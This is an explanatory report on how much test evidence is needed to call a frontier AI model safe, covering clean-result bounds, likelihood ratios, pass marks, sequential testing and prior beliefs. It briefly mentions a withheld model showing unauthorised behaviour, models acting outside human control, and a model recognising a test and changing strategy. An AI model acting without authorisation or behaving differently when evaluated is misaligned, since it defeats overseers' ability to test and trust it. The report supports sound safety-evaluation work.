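# How the evidence needed to call a frontier AI model safe depends on the test data available

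## What it means to call a model safe, and what can count as the bar

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. After training the model, its developer runs tests and must decide, often with a release date already planned, whether the results justify calling it safe. The harms at issue are severe, such as help with building biological weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, or a model acting outside human control. There are far fewer tests than ways people will use the model, and some of the most important capabilities may appear too rarely to show up in testing.

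In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had planned to release it in October. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

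Jain's remark leaves open what the bar is. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared the withheld model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no carmaker would sell. The comparison suits a model that testers have already seen misbehave. It helps less with a model that has passed every test when the tests were few and the conditions easy, and most of the difficulty in setting a bar comes from such models.

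Calling a model safe also goes further than reporting its test results. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate the descriptive statement that a model achieves some score from the normative statement that it is safe enough. Only the normative statement supports a release, and it needs a standard that the score cannot supply. Developers increasingly set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a typical safety case leaves some doubt. Calling a model safe therefore means judging that the remaining probability of its being unsafe is low enough to act on.

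### What tests can prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm more likely. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the routes by which the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those routes, and try to get the model to perform them. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the model. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out what a model can do.

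The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of practice, sorts these assessments into three types. The type that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts think is a barrier to causing real harm, such as laboratory skill that a novice lacks. The most realistic type simulates a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it.

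In this report, a hit is a single test in which the model shows the dangerous capability or behaviour that the testers are looking for, and a clean result is a set of tests with no hits. A false clearance means calling a model safe when it is not, which can happen even after a clean result. A false alarm means treating a model as unsafe when it is safe.

How much a week of empty traps should reassure the homeowner depends partly on how likely mice were beforehand. They are more likely in a farmhouse beside a grain store than in a tenth-floor flat. For a model, the prior odds are the odds that it is unsafe, as judged before the tests. A test result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Suppose the traps stay empty one week in ten in a house with mice, and every week in a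 house without them. The ratio for an empty week is then 0.1, so the odds of mice fall to a tenth of what they were. If the mice are shy and avoid the traps nine weeks in ten, the ratio is 0.9 and the odds barely change.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) bases its argument on an asymmetry between success and failure. A model that completes a task certainly has the capability, so a success sets a lower bound on what it can do. A failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance.

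Their main example came from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software and tools through which a model works. With it, the model exploited 71% of these flaws in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as the limit of the model's ability would therefore have been a serious mistake.

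GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, but the problem remains. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Ruling one out means showing, to a stated confidence, that the model lacks it.

The asymmetry has limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred with one that misbehaves half as often, and finds that a clean run of 520 prompts is then stronger evidence than a single observed harm. A clean run is informative when testers have good reason to expect misbehavior. But that comparison concerns how often a model misbehaves under one fixed procedure. Kaur gives a clean result almost no weight as evidence about whether any procedure could bring out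 the capability, which is close to what Barnett and Thiergart held.

### Four meanings of "the bar"

When a developer says that a model met the bar, the bar may be the developer's tolerated risk, which is the highest probability that the model is unsafe at which the developer will still release it. Tests can't determine this number, because it depends on how much danger the developer is willing to accept. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through policy and habit, and that there is no established way to check these choices before a release.

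The bar can also be the required strength of evidence, which is how far test results must shift belief towards safety before release. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio, derived from the prior odds and the loss ratio (the loss from a false clearance divided by the loss from a false alarm). The calculation does not use the number of tests.

A more concrete bar is a pass mark, the observed test result, such as a number of hits, that counts as passing. It is the only kind of bar that an outsider could check directly against a sheet of results. In biology, for example, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers who are reassured if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on key technical tasks.

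The bar also includes a default, which is what the developer does when the evidence is inconclusive. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation under which development stops if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. Bengio and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report that several companies instead released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, when they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers' written policies differ on what should happen in this situation. Holding a model back also carries some risk, because the company may keep using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

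An example with invented numbers shows how these meanings differ. Suppose that a developer tolerates a 1% probability that a released model is unsafe, and holds a model back by default. Before testing, it puts the probability that a new model is unsafe at 50%, so the test results have to raise the odds that the model is safe 99-fold. An unsafe model would show the capability in one test out of ten. Graders would mistakenly record the capability in a safe model in one test out of a hundred.

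| | 40 tests | 50 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Required strength of evidence | 99-fold | 99-fold | 99-fold |
| Pass mark | none exists | no hits | six hits or fewer |
| Default | hold back | hold back | hold back |

With 40 tests, no result is strong enough to pass. Even a clean one shifts the odds only about 45-fold, so the developer falls back on its default decision. With 50 tests, only a clean result is strong enough. With 200, up to six recorded hits are compatible with release, because an unsafe model would have produced about 20. The developer demands exactly as much proof as before, although allowing six hits would look lax to someone who saw only the pass mark.

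The required strength of evidence can also change while the tolerated risk stays the same. If the model is a small update to one already in wide use, the developer might put the prior probability that it is unsafe at 5%. Reducing the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of just over five then brings the risk down to 1%, so the 40 clean tests that were too few for the new model are more than enough for the update.

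### Two opposed intuitions

Many people feel that the bar should be stricter when test data are thin, because a developer that has tested a model in only a few situations has no grounds for assuming it is safe in the others. The Frontier Model Forum similarly favors sending more models on to further assessment because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, also holds that waiting for conclusive evidence before taking precautions is not viable when the potential harms are severe.

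One might instead think that thin data call for a looser bar, because otherwise no model could pass. If current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, a rule that required this would stop every frontier model, including the harmless ones. Blocking or delaying models has drawbacks. The International AI Safety Report describes the use of these systems in healthcare and scientific research, and notes that a cautious company may lose market share to a less cautious one while it runs more tests. The Google DeepMind agenda acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Neither document argues for a lower safety standard, but the case for one draws on the same facts. Policymakers face a version of this problem that the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while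 waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

Neither intuition specifies whether to change the required strength of evidence or the tolerated risk. If the developer with 40 clean tests loosened the required strength of evidence and accepted the 45-fold shift as enough, the remaining probability that the model is unsafe would be about 2.2%. The developer would have more than doubled its tolerated risk of 1%, perhaps without anyone deciding to. Cutting the tolerated risk from 1% to 0.1% would change nothing, because no result from 40 tests could meet even the 1% limit. The outcome would still depend on what the developer does by default when the evidence falls short.

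The conflict would matter less if developers could always run more tests. They often can for common faults, but it is much harder for capabilities that are rare but severe, partly because detecting rare failures takes so many prompts. On Kaur's figures, a model that produces a harmful output once in 10,000 prompts would still produce none in a 520-prompt test about 95% of the time. The better tests also take more time and resources. Frontier Model Forum reports that automated comparisons take days and bottleneck assessments up to a couple of weeks, while full simulations need so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often work with limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

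Some tests cannot be run at any budget. Nobody can let a group of novices build a real pathogen to see whether the model helps, so evaluators test a harmless substitute. Failure on the substitute is reassuring only if the real task requires the same skill. An attacker, or the model itself, might find a route to the same harm that evaluators did not anticipate, and Barnett and Thiergart note that such a route would invalidate the inference.

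How much harm a miss does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A developer that offers a model through its own online service can learn from early use and add restrictions or withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm that comes without warning. A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore Consensus, describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and add that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

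## How much a test with no dangerous results shows

A set of tests with no dangerous results puts an upper limit on how often the model can be producing such results, but the next test could still have produced one. The limit is easy to calculate if the tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another.

Call the probability that a single test produces a hit the hit rate, p. Each test then comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a hit rate of 1% gets through 100 tests without a hit 37% of the time, but through 300 only about 5% of the time. So after 300 clean tests, either the hit rate is below about 1% or something fairly unlikely has happened. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest hit rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

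upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n once n exceeds a few dozen. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

| Clean tests | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Hits still possible per million similar uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
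| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.003% | about 30 |

Even 30 in a million may be too many for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce about one harmful output a day. A developer would need about three million clean tests to show that the rate was that low.

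The 95% describes the reliability of the method. A developer that used it on many models with hit rates above the limit would wrongly clear at most one in twenty. It is not the probability that a particular model is below the limit, because that also depends on how likely this was before testing. The two figures nearly match if every hit rate from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely before testing. In that case, 299 clean tests give a 95.1% probability that the rate is below 1%. But this assumption makes the model as likely to show the capability in most tests as in a minority of them, which is strange for a rare capability.

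Many evaluations calculate error bars with a formula that fails when no test gives a dangerous result. The formula multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, divides by the number of tests and takes the square root. If the observed rate is zero, the error bar is zero too, so even a single test without a dangerous result would seem to prove that the model never produces one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examine this formula in *Position*, using 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 test questions. With 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Small sets are common because good questions are expensive. One benchmark of 510 legal documents cost an estimated $2 million to label.

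Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval because they consider the exact method used above too cautious for general use. That is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but a developer enforcing a low limit should be careful with it. The upper end of a one-sided Wilson interval falls below 1% after only 268 clean tests, and a model with a hit rate of exactly 1% would produce no hits in 268 tests 6.8% of the time. Their main simulations drew true hit rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so very few of the simulated models were near 1%. A method can be accurate on average over that range and still clear too many models at the low end, where safety limits lie.

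### Why the pass mark moves with the number of tests

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the hit rate is below 1%. The developer needs 299 clean tests, because a model with a hit rate of exactly 1% would pass 298 tests slightly more than 5% of the time. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the same calculation to certifying software that estimates whether a shopper is under age. The paper rounds the number of tests up, so 60 tests without a failure support a limit of 5%, 600 a limit of 0.5% and 1,500 a limit of 0.2%.

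If a hit turns up during the 299 tests, the model fails, but more testing could still show that its hit rate is below 1%. To calculate an upper bound when there are hits, the developer adds up the probabilities of getting the observed number of hits or any smaller number. The bound is the highest hit rate at which that sum is still 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that it is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. Low counts become less likely as the true rate rises, so if the true rate is above the bound, the observed count must be among the lowest results, which together have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

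Applied to the 1% limit, the method gives these pass marks.

| Tests | Most hits allowed | Observed rate allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.21% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% | over 99.9% |

The limit and the confidence are the same in every row, but the observed rate the developer allows rises from zero in 299 tests to 0.83% in 10,000. A model at the limit produces about three hits in 299 tests on average, so it can produce none by luck. In 10,000 tests it produces about 100, give or take about ten, and will seldom produce as few as 83. With more tests, the developer can therefore accept an observed rate much closer to the limit without taking on more risk.

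The last column shows that extra tests reduce false alarms. A model with half the permitted hit rate fails the 299-test version nearly four times out of five. Small test sets protect the public from a model at the limit as well as large ones do, but they also fail many models that are within the limit.

A developer that fixed the pass mark instead would change its standard unintentionally. If it still allowed no hits in 10,000 tests, it would be requiring a hit rate below 0.03%. If it applied the 0.83% allowed in 10,000 tests to 299 tests, it would permit two hits, and a model exactly at the limit would pass 42% of the time. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues similarly distinguish between allowing a fixed number of failures and allowing a fixed ratio. With a fixed number, adding a test can only make the set harder to pass, which suits a regulator that wants a series of increasingly strict tests.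 The researchers favour allowing no failures where testing is cheap and easy to repeat, partly because allowing failures can hide faults in the test set.

Allowing hits makes sense only if the developer wants to know how often something happens. If it wants to know whether the model can do something at all, one genuine hit is enough to show that it can, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, but a test with no hits leaves the question open. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson method to samples from a language model and in one setting found no harmful outputs. The lower bound on the probability of a harmful output was therefore zero, so the result could not distinguish a model that never produces harmful outputs from one that rarely does.

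### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper bound shows which hit rates are consistent with a result. To update the odds that a model is unsafe, a developer must also choose a hit rate that would count as acceptable. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which has hit rate p, with an acceptable one that has some fraction of that rate. The fraction is usually a half, because the most common claim in safety reports is that the rate of harm was halved. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable after n clean tests is then [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

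How much a clean result shows depends heavily on the alternative being compared. In the running example, 299 clean tests reduce the odds of a 1% hit rate about 20-fold if the alternative is a model that never produces hits. The reduction is only about 4.5-fold if the alternative is a model with an acceptable rate of 0.5%, because that model would often have produced a hit too. Kaur's sample sizes are therefore about twice what they would be if safe models never produced hits.

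| Effect on the odds that the model is unsafe | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each column needs about ten times as many clean tests as the one to its left. If the number of tests anyone can run is limited, a clean result cannot supply the required evidence below a certain hit rate, which Kaur calls the boundary. With a limit of N tests and a required likelihood ratio of τ, the boundary is about −ln τ / (N/2). For a limit of 100,000 tests, it is about 0.0014%, or one hit in 72,000 tests, if the developer only wants to halve the odds. It rises to about one in 11,000 if the developer wants to cut the odds to a hundredth.

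Kaur proves that above the boundary, a feasible number of clean tests always provides the required evidence, and the developer can calculate that number before starting. Kaur also proves that no feasible number is enough below the boundary, however varied the prompts are. Nobody has measured the relevant rates well, so Kaur does not claim that any particular biological or chemical capability falls below the boundary. If one does, building a larger benchmark is a waste of effort, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

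The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and it suits some kinds of test better than others. To check their method, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million outputs from each model, and used a program to score them all. Where experts must run or grade each test, as in many biology assessments, even a few hundred tests may be too expensive. The range of hit rates that can feasibly be tested is therefore much narrower for these realistic assessments than for automated ones.

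Kaur also calculates the hit rate at which a clean result and a single hit are equally strong evidence. For 520 prompts, this rate is 0.133%, or about one hit in 750 prompts. Below that rate, a single hit is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 0.01%, a clean result changes the odds by less than 3%, while a single hit almost doubles them. A single hit cannot more than double the odds because the acceptable model in the comparison also produces hits, at half the rate.

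Above the crossing point the clean run is stronger, as in Kaur's comparison of a 1% rate with half that rate. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model should produce about five hits and the acceptable one between two and three, so even a run with one hit favours the acceptable model. One hit cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about sevenfold, compared with fourteenfold for a clean run. With 520 prompts, one hit counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. The same effect lets one hit in 473 tests meet the 1% limit.

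### How existing benchmarks measure up

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Keeping the chance of a false clearance below 5% requires 299 prompts if the hit rate is 1%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If the hit rate is 0.1%, it requires 2,995, which is more than any of them has. A model with a hit rate of 0.1% would produce no hits 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 73% of the time on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT.

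Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes many more tests than showing that one model is below a limit. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, the suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that fall. If the old rate was 8%, half of the suites were large enough.

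The audit measures only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the hit rates, and two of the suites do not test for harmful outputs. One uses harmless prompts to find models that refuse too much, and the other is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The audit does establish how much a clean run of a given length could show if the suite tested for the right thing. A clean run of AdvBench supports an upper bound of 0.57%, and a clean run of 2,100 prompts supports a bound of 0.14%.

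Developers could publish such bounds without running more tests. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one measurement of harm that included the exact numbers of both hits and tests. It was in the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer in the running example could not have released a model on that result, but it also could not have concluded that the true rate was above 1%.

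All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, share one hit rate and are graded the same way throughout. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so a clean result from them is weaker evidence, and test prompts may not resemble real users' requests. For some capabilities, a stricter grader that also flags borderline outputs can raise the hit rate enough to bring the category back above the boundary.

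The result also depends heavily on how many times each prompt is tried, because language models choose their words partly at random. When Angell and colleagues took one output for each of the 313 harmful requests, the model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 outputs for each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The requests included none of the tricks that people use to get round a model's training. A developer that tries each prompt once can estimate how often the model complies overall, but learns little about which requests a persistent user could eventually get answered.

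### Whether cleverer sampling could move the boundary

The number of tests needed now grows in proportion to 1/p, so a capability that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. Kaur says the boundary would move if someone found a way to bring out rare harms for which the number grew more slowly. But Kaur suspects that adaptive testing will make the problem worse, because a model that recognises a test may use one strategy throughout, and further tests would then add little. Kaur argues for this but does not claim to have proved it.

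Angell and colleagues' method looks like a candidate. They alter the model's internal activations while it runs, which makes harmful outputs much more common. They then sample from the altered model and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would produce harm. Statisticians have long used this technique, called importance sampling, for rare events. On several benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful outputs would show only that the rate was below about 0.6%.

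This method avoids the boundary without refuting Kaur's proof, which covers only tests that sample from the model itself and count harmful outputs. A 10- to 20-fold saving is useful, but it shifts the boundary by a constant factor, and Kaur asked for a method that scales better as harms become rarer. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and an altered model that produces the same kinds of harm as the original. Angell and colleagues tested it on small open models. Each estimate applies to one prompt, and they found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They could still use a set of these estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

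Testers can also get more evidence from each test by choosing a better procedure. Kaur's formula also covers a skilled attack campaign that usually succeeds against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones. A few repetitions of such a campaign without a dangerous result can give stronger evidence of safety than thousands of routine prompts.

### Stopping early, and testing for many capabilities

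Developers can usually look at some results before running all their tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi address this in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They start by assuming that the model's hit rate is at or above a safety threshold, and testers may conclude that the capability is absent only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption. Because the test is one-sided, a lack of evidence never counts in the model's favour.

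Looking at results partway through testing is risky without a plan. Suppose the developer in the running example gets one hit in its 299 tests, extends the run to 473 and applies the pass mark for that number. Each pass mark is correct by itself, but a model at the 1% limit now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer would also extend the run to 628 tests and allow two hits, the probability reaches 9.3%.

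Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which allows continuous checking. The developer updates the likelihood ratio after every test and stops once it crosses one of two limits set in advance. For example, a developer might want to distinguish a hit rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and stop when the results favour either by 20 to 1. With no hits, it can clear the model after 332 tests. One hit extends the run to 587 tests, and if two hits occur within about the first 180, the model fails. A model with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 425 tests on average. A fixed-length test with error rates of at most 5% in both directions would need 628.

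This example needs about a third fewer tests, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% on average when the capability really is absent. This helps most when each test is expensive. It helps little with very rare capabilities, because going from 100,000 tests to 60,000 shifts the boundary much less than moving one column in Kaur's table does.

Frontier developers also test for many dangerous capabilities, and a 5% chance of error on each one makes at least one error more likely with every capability added. If a model were exactly at the 1% limit for ten unrelated capabilities, and the developer ran 299 tests for each, the developer would wrongly report at least one of them as absent about 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten would need 99.5%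 confidence and 528 clean tests. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength, applies the Bonferroni standard to the strongest, and applies progressively easier standards to the rest.

A developer needs a correction if it publishes ten separate findings, or adds safeguards only for the capabilities it has not ruled out, because one false clearance among the ten can do harm. It does not need the correction if it releases the model only after a clean result on all ten, because an unsafe model must still pass the test for the dangerous capability it has, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%. The problem with this rule is false alarms, since a model with a hit rate of just 0.1% on each capability would pass all ten sets of 299 tests only about 5% of the time.

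Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found, in agreement with Kaur's audit, that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent used too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, fifty trials without a hit are consistent with a hit rate of up to 5.8%, so they cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

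### From one hit rate to a broad capability

A hit rate measures how the model does on one kind of test, but a developer usually wants to make a broader claim, such as that the model is safe in every setting where people will use it. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited number of tests can support such a claim.

Their answer for average performance depends on how much the settings have in common. If they share nothing, the developer has to test each one separately, so doubling the number of settings doubles the number of tests. Halving the margin of error quadruples it. Finding only the worst setting takes no fewer tests, because any setting could be the worst. If the settings overlap, the developer can draw one shared pool of tests and reweight the results for each setting, much as Angell and colleagues reweight outputs. The number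 of tests then depends mainly on how much the settings differ from the best shared pool. If that difference stays small, going from 10 settings to 1,000 at most triples the number of tests. These results assume that the developer knows the settings in advance.

Claims that a model never fails are much harder to support. Wu and colleagues study simple computer programs that fail on one unbroken block of inputs and work everywhere else. Suppose the inputs are 40 binary digits long, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and the program fails on a randomly placed block of 270,000. A tester who tries a million inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block, whichever inputs they choose. The program is short because it needs only two comparisons to define the block, so a tester can try far more inputs than the program has characters and still miss the fault.

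This is compatible with the rule of three. A million clean tests on random inputs would show that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million, which still allows more than three million failures. That might be good enough for a user who sends ordinary requests, but a low average failure rate doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the failing block or learns about it from someone else.

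Knowing how failures are distributed can make up for having few tests. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that report whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. A program that uses the wrong positions gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests will expose it 99.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks, but they have proved it only for simple circuits. They leave open which other kinds of model have enough structure for a few tests to be conclusive.

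## How costs and prior beliefs set the evidence required

A clean test result lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a calculable amount. How large a reduction a developer should require depends on how bad it would be to call an unsafe model safe or a safe one unsafe, and on how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose that holding back a safe model costs one unit, which covers lost revenue, wasted work and the benefits that users go without. Releasing an unsafe model costs L units, so L is the loss ratio. If the model has a probability r of being unsafe, releasing it has an expected loss of L × r, and holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − r. Releasing is the better choice, or at least no worse, when L × r is no greater than 1 − r. In terms of odds, the developer should release if

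r / (1 − r) ≤ 1/L

The tolerated risk is therefore 1/(L + 1). The developer in the opening example, who tolerated a 1% risk, was in effect treating a false clearance as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A loss ratio of 100 gives a tolerated risk of 0.99%, and a loss ratio of 1,000 gives about 0.1%.

Test results multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

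Kaur derives the same threshold, in which the number of tests does not appear.

Only the product of L and the prior odds matters, so overestimating either one tenfold has the same effect. The number of tests needed grows slowly with the stakes, because each clean test multiplies the odds by the same factor. If an unsafe model has a hit rate of 1% and an acceptable one has a hit rate of 0.5%, each tenfold increase in L requires about 457 more clean tests.

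The rule assumes that correct decisions cause no loss, but a company may keep using a withheld model internally. If internal use of an unsafe model would still do a fifth of the harm that release would, withholding it avoids only 80 of the 100 units of harm, and the loss ratio falls from 100 to 80.

### When the prior settles the matter

Suppose two developers have each run 300 clean tests and want to distinguish a hit rate of 1% from an acceptable rate of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)^300, or about 0.22. Both use a loss ratio of 100, so the odds that the rate is 1% must be no higher than 1 to 100 after testing.

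Two developers have the same test results and the same view of the costs, but they disagree about how likely the model was to be unsafe before testing. The first starts from even odds that it is unsafe. The results bring the odds down to 0.22, an 18% probability, so the developer must hold the model back. It would have needed 915 clean tests to release it. The second starts from odds of 1 to 50 and ends at about 1 to 227, a 0.44% probability, so it may release the model. It would have needed only 138 clean tests.

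The table gives the highest prior probability that the model is unsafe at which a clean result permits release. L is still 100, and the acceptable hit rate is half the unsafe rate.

| Clean tests | Unsafe hit rate of 1% | Unsafe hit rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.04% |
| 300 | 4.3% | 1.15% |
| 915 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 2.6% |

With 2,000 tests for the more common capability, only a developer who was nearly certain beforehand that the model was unsafe would still withhold it. For the rarer capability, 300 clean tests change the decision only if the developer initially put the risk between 0.99% and 1.15%. Above that range, the developer must withhold the model despite the clean tests, and below it, the developer could have released the model without testing.

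Physicists accept that the evidence they need depends on what they already believe. By convention, particle physicists announce a discovery only at "five sigma", meaning that chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than about once in three million experiments. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) argues for a graded scale instead. He suggests three sigma for a way of producing top quarks that established theory predicted, and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. His scale also accounts for how important the claim is, how many places the experimenters looked, and how hard it is to estimate errors in the equipment.

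A frontier developer normally sets its own prior and has an interest in setting it low. In the example, after 300 clean tests, lowering the prior from 5% to 4% changes the decision from withholding the model to releasing it, and few outsiders could say which figure was right. Kaur therefore proposes a template for reporting clean results in which developers publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their threshold. Kaur also wants developers to register their decision criteria in advance, which would stop them from choosing a prior after seeing the results.

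A good track record gives only limited support for believing that a new model is safe. If a developer has released 20 models and none proved unsafe, the bound for clean results still allows up to 14% of such models to be unsafe. Supporting prior odds of 1 to 50 that a model is unsafe would take about 150 safe models. This also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers usually build new models to do more.

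### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers have a method for assessors who know something in advance but not enough to specify a complete prior. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that anyone who specifies all of these probabilities is likely to add assumptions they cannot justify. Such assumptions have little effect on the result when there is plenty of data, but they can determine it when testers have seen few failures or none.

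Zhao and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars, ask the assessor to state only defensible prior beliefs, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor reports that conclusion.

They prove that in their setting the least favourable prior puts all of its probability on two failure rates. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a model's hit rate is at most 0.5%, and wants to show that it is no higher than 1%. After a clean result, the least favourable prior puts the 80% at 0.5%, where a good model is most likely to produce a hit, and the other 20% just above 1%, where a bad model is most likely to pass every test. After 300 clean tests, the developer can claim 94.8% confidence that the rate is no higher than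 1%. Meeting a loss ratio of 100 would take 639 clean tests. For a clean result, Kaur's comparison of two hit rates gives the same answer as this worst case.

The developer can learn from clean tests only if it has some reason to believe that the model's hit rate is well below the 1% limit. If it could say only that the rate was probably below 1%, the least favourable prior would put good models at 1% and bad ones just above it. No number of clean tests could then distinguish the two, so the developer's confidence would never rise.

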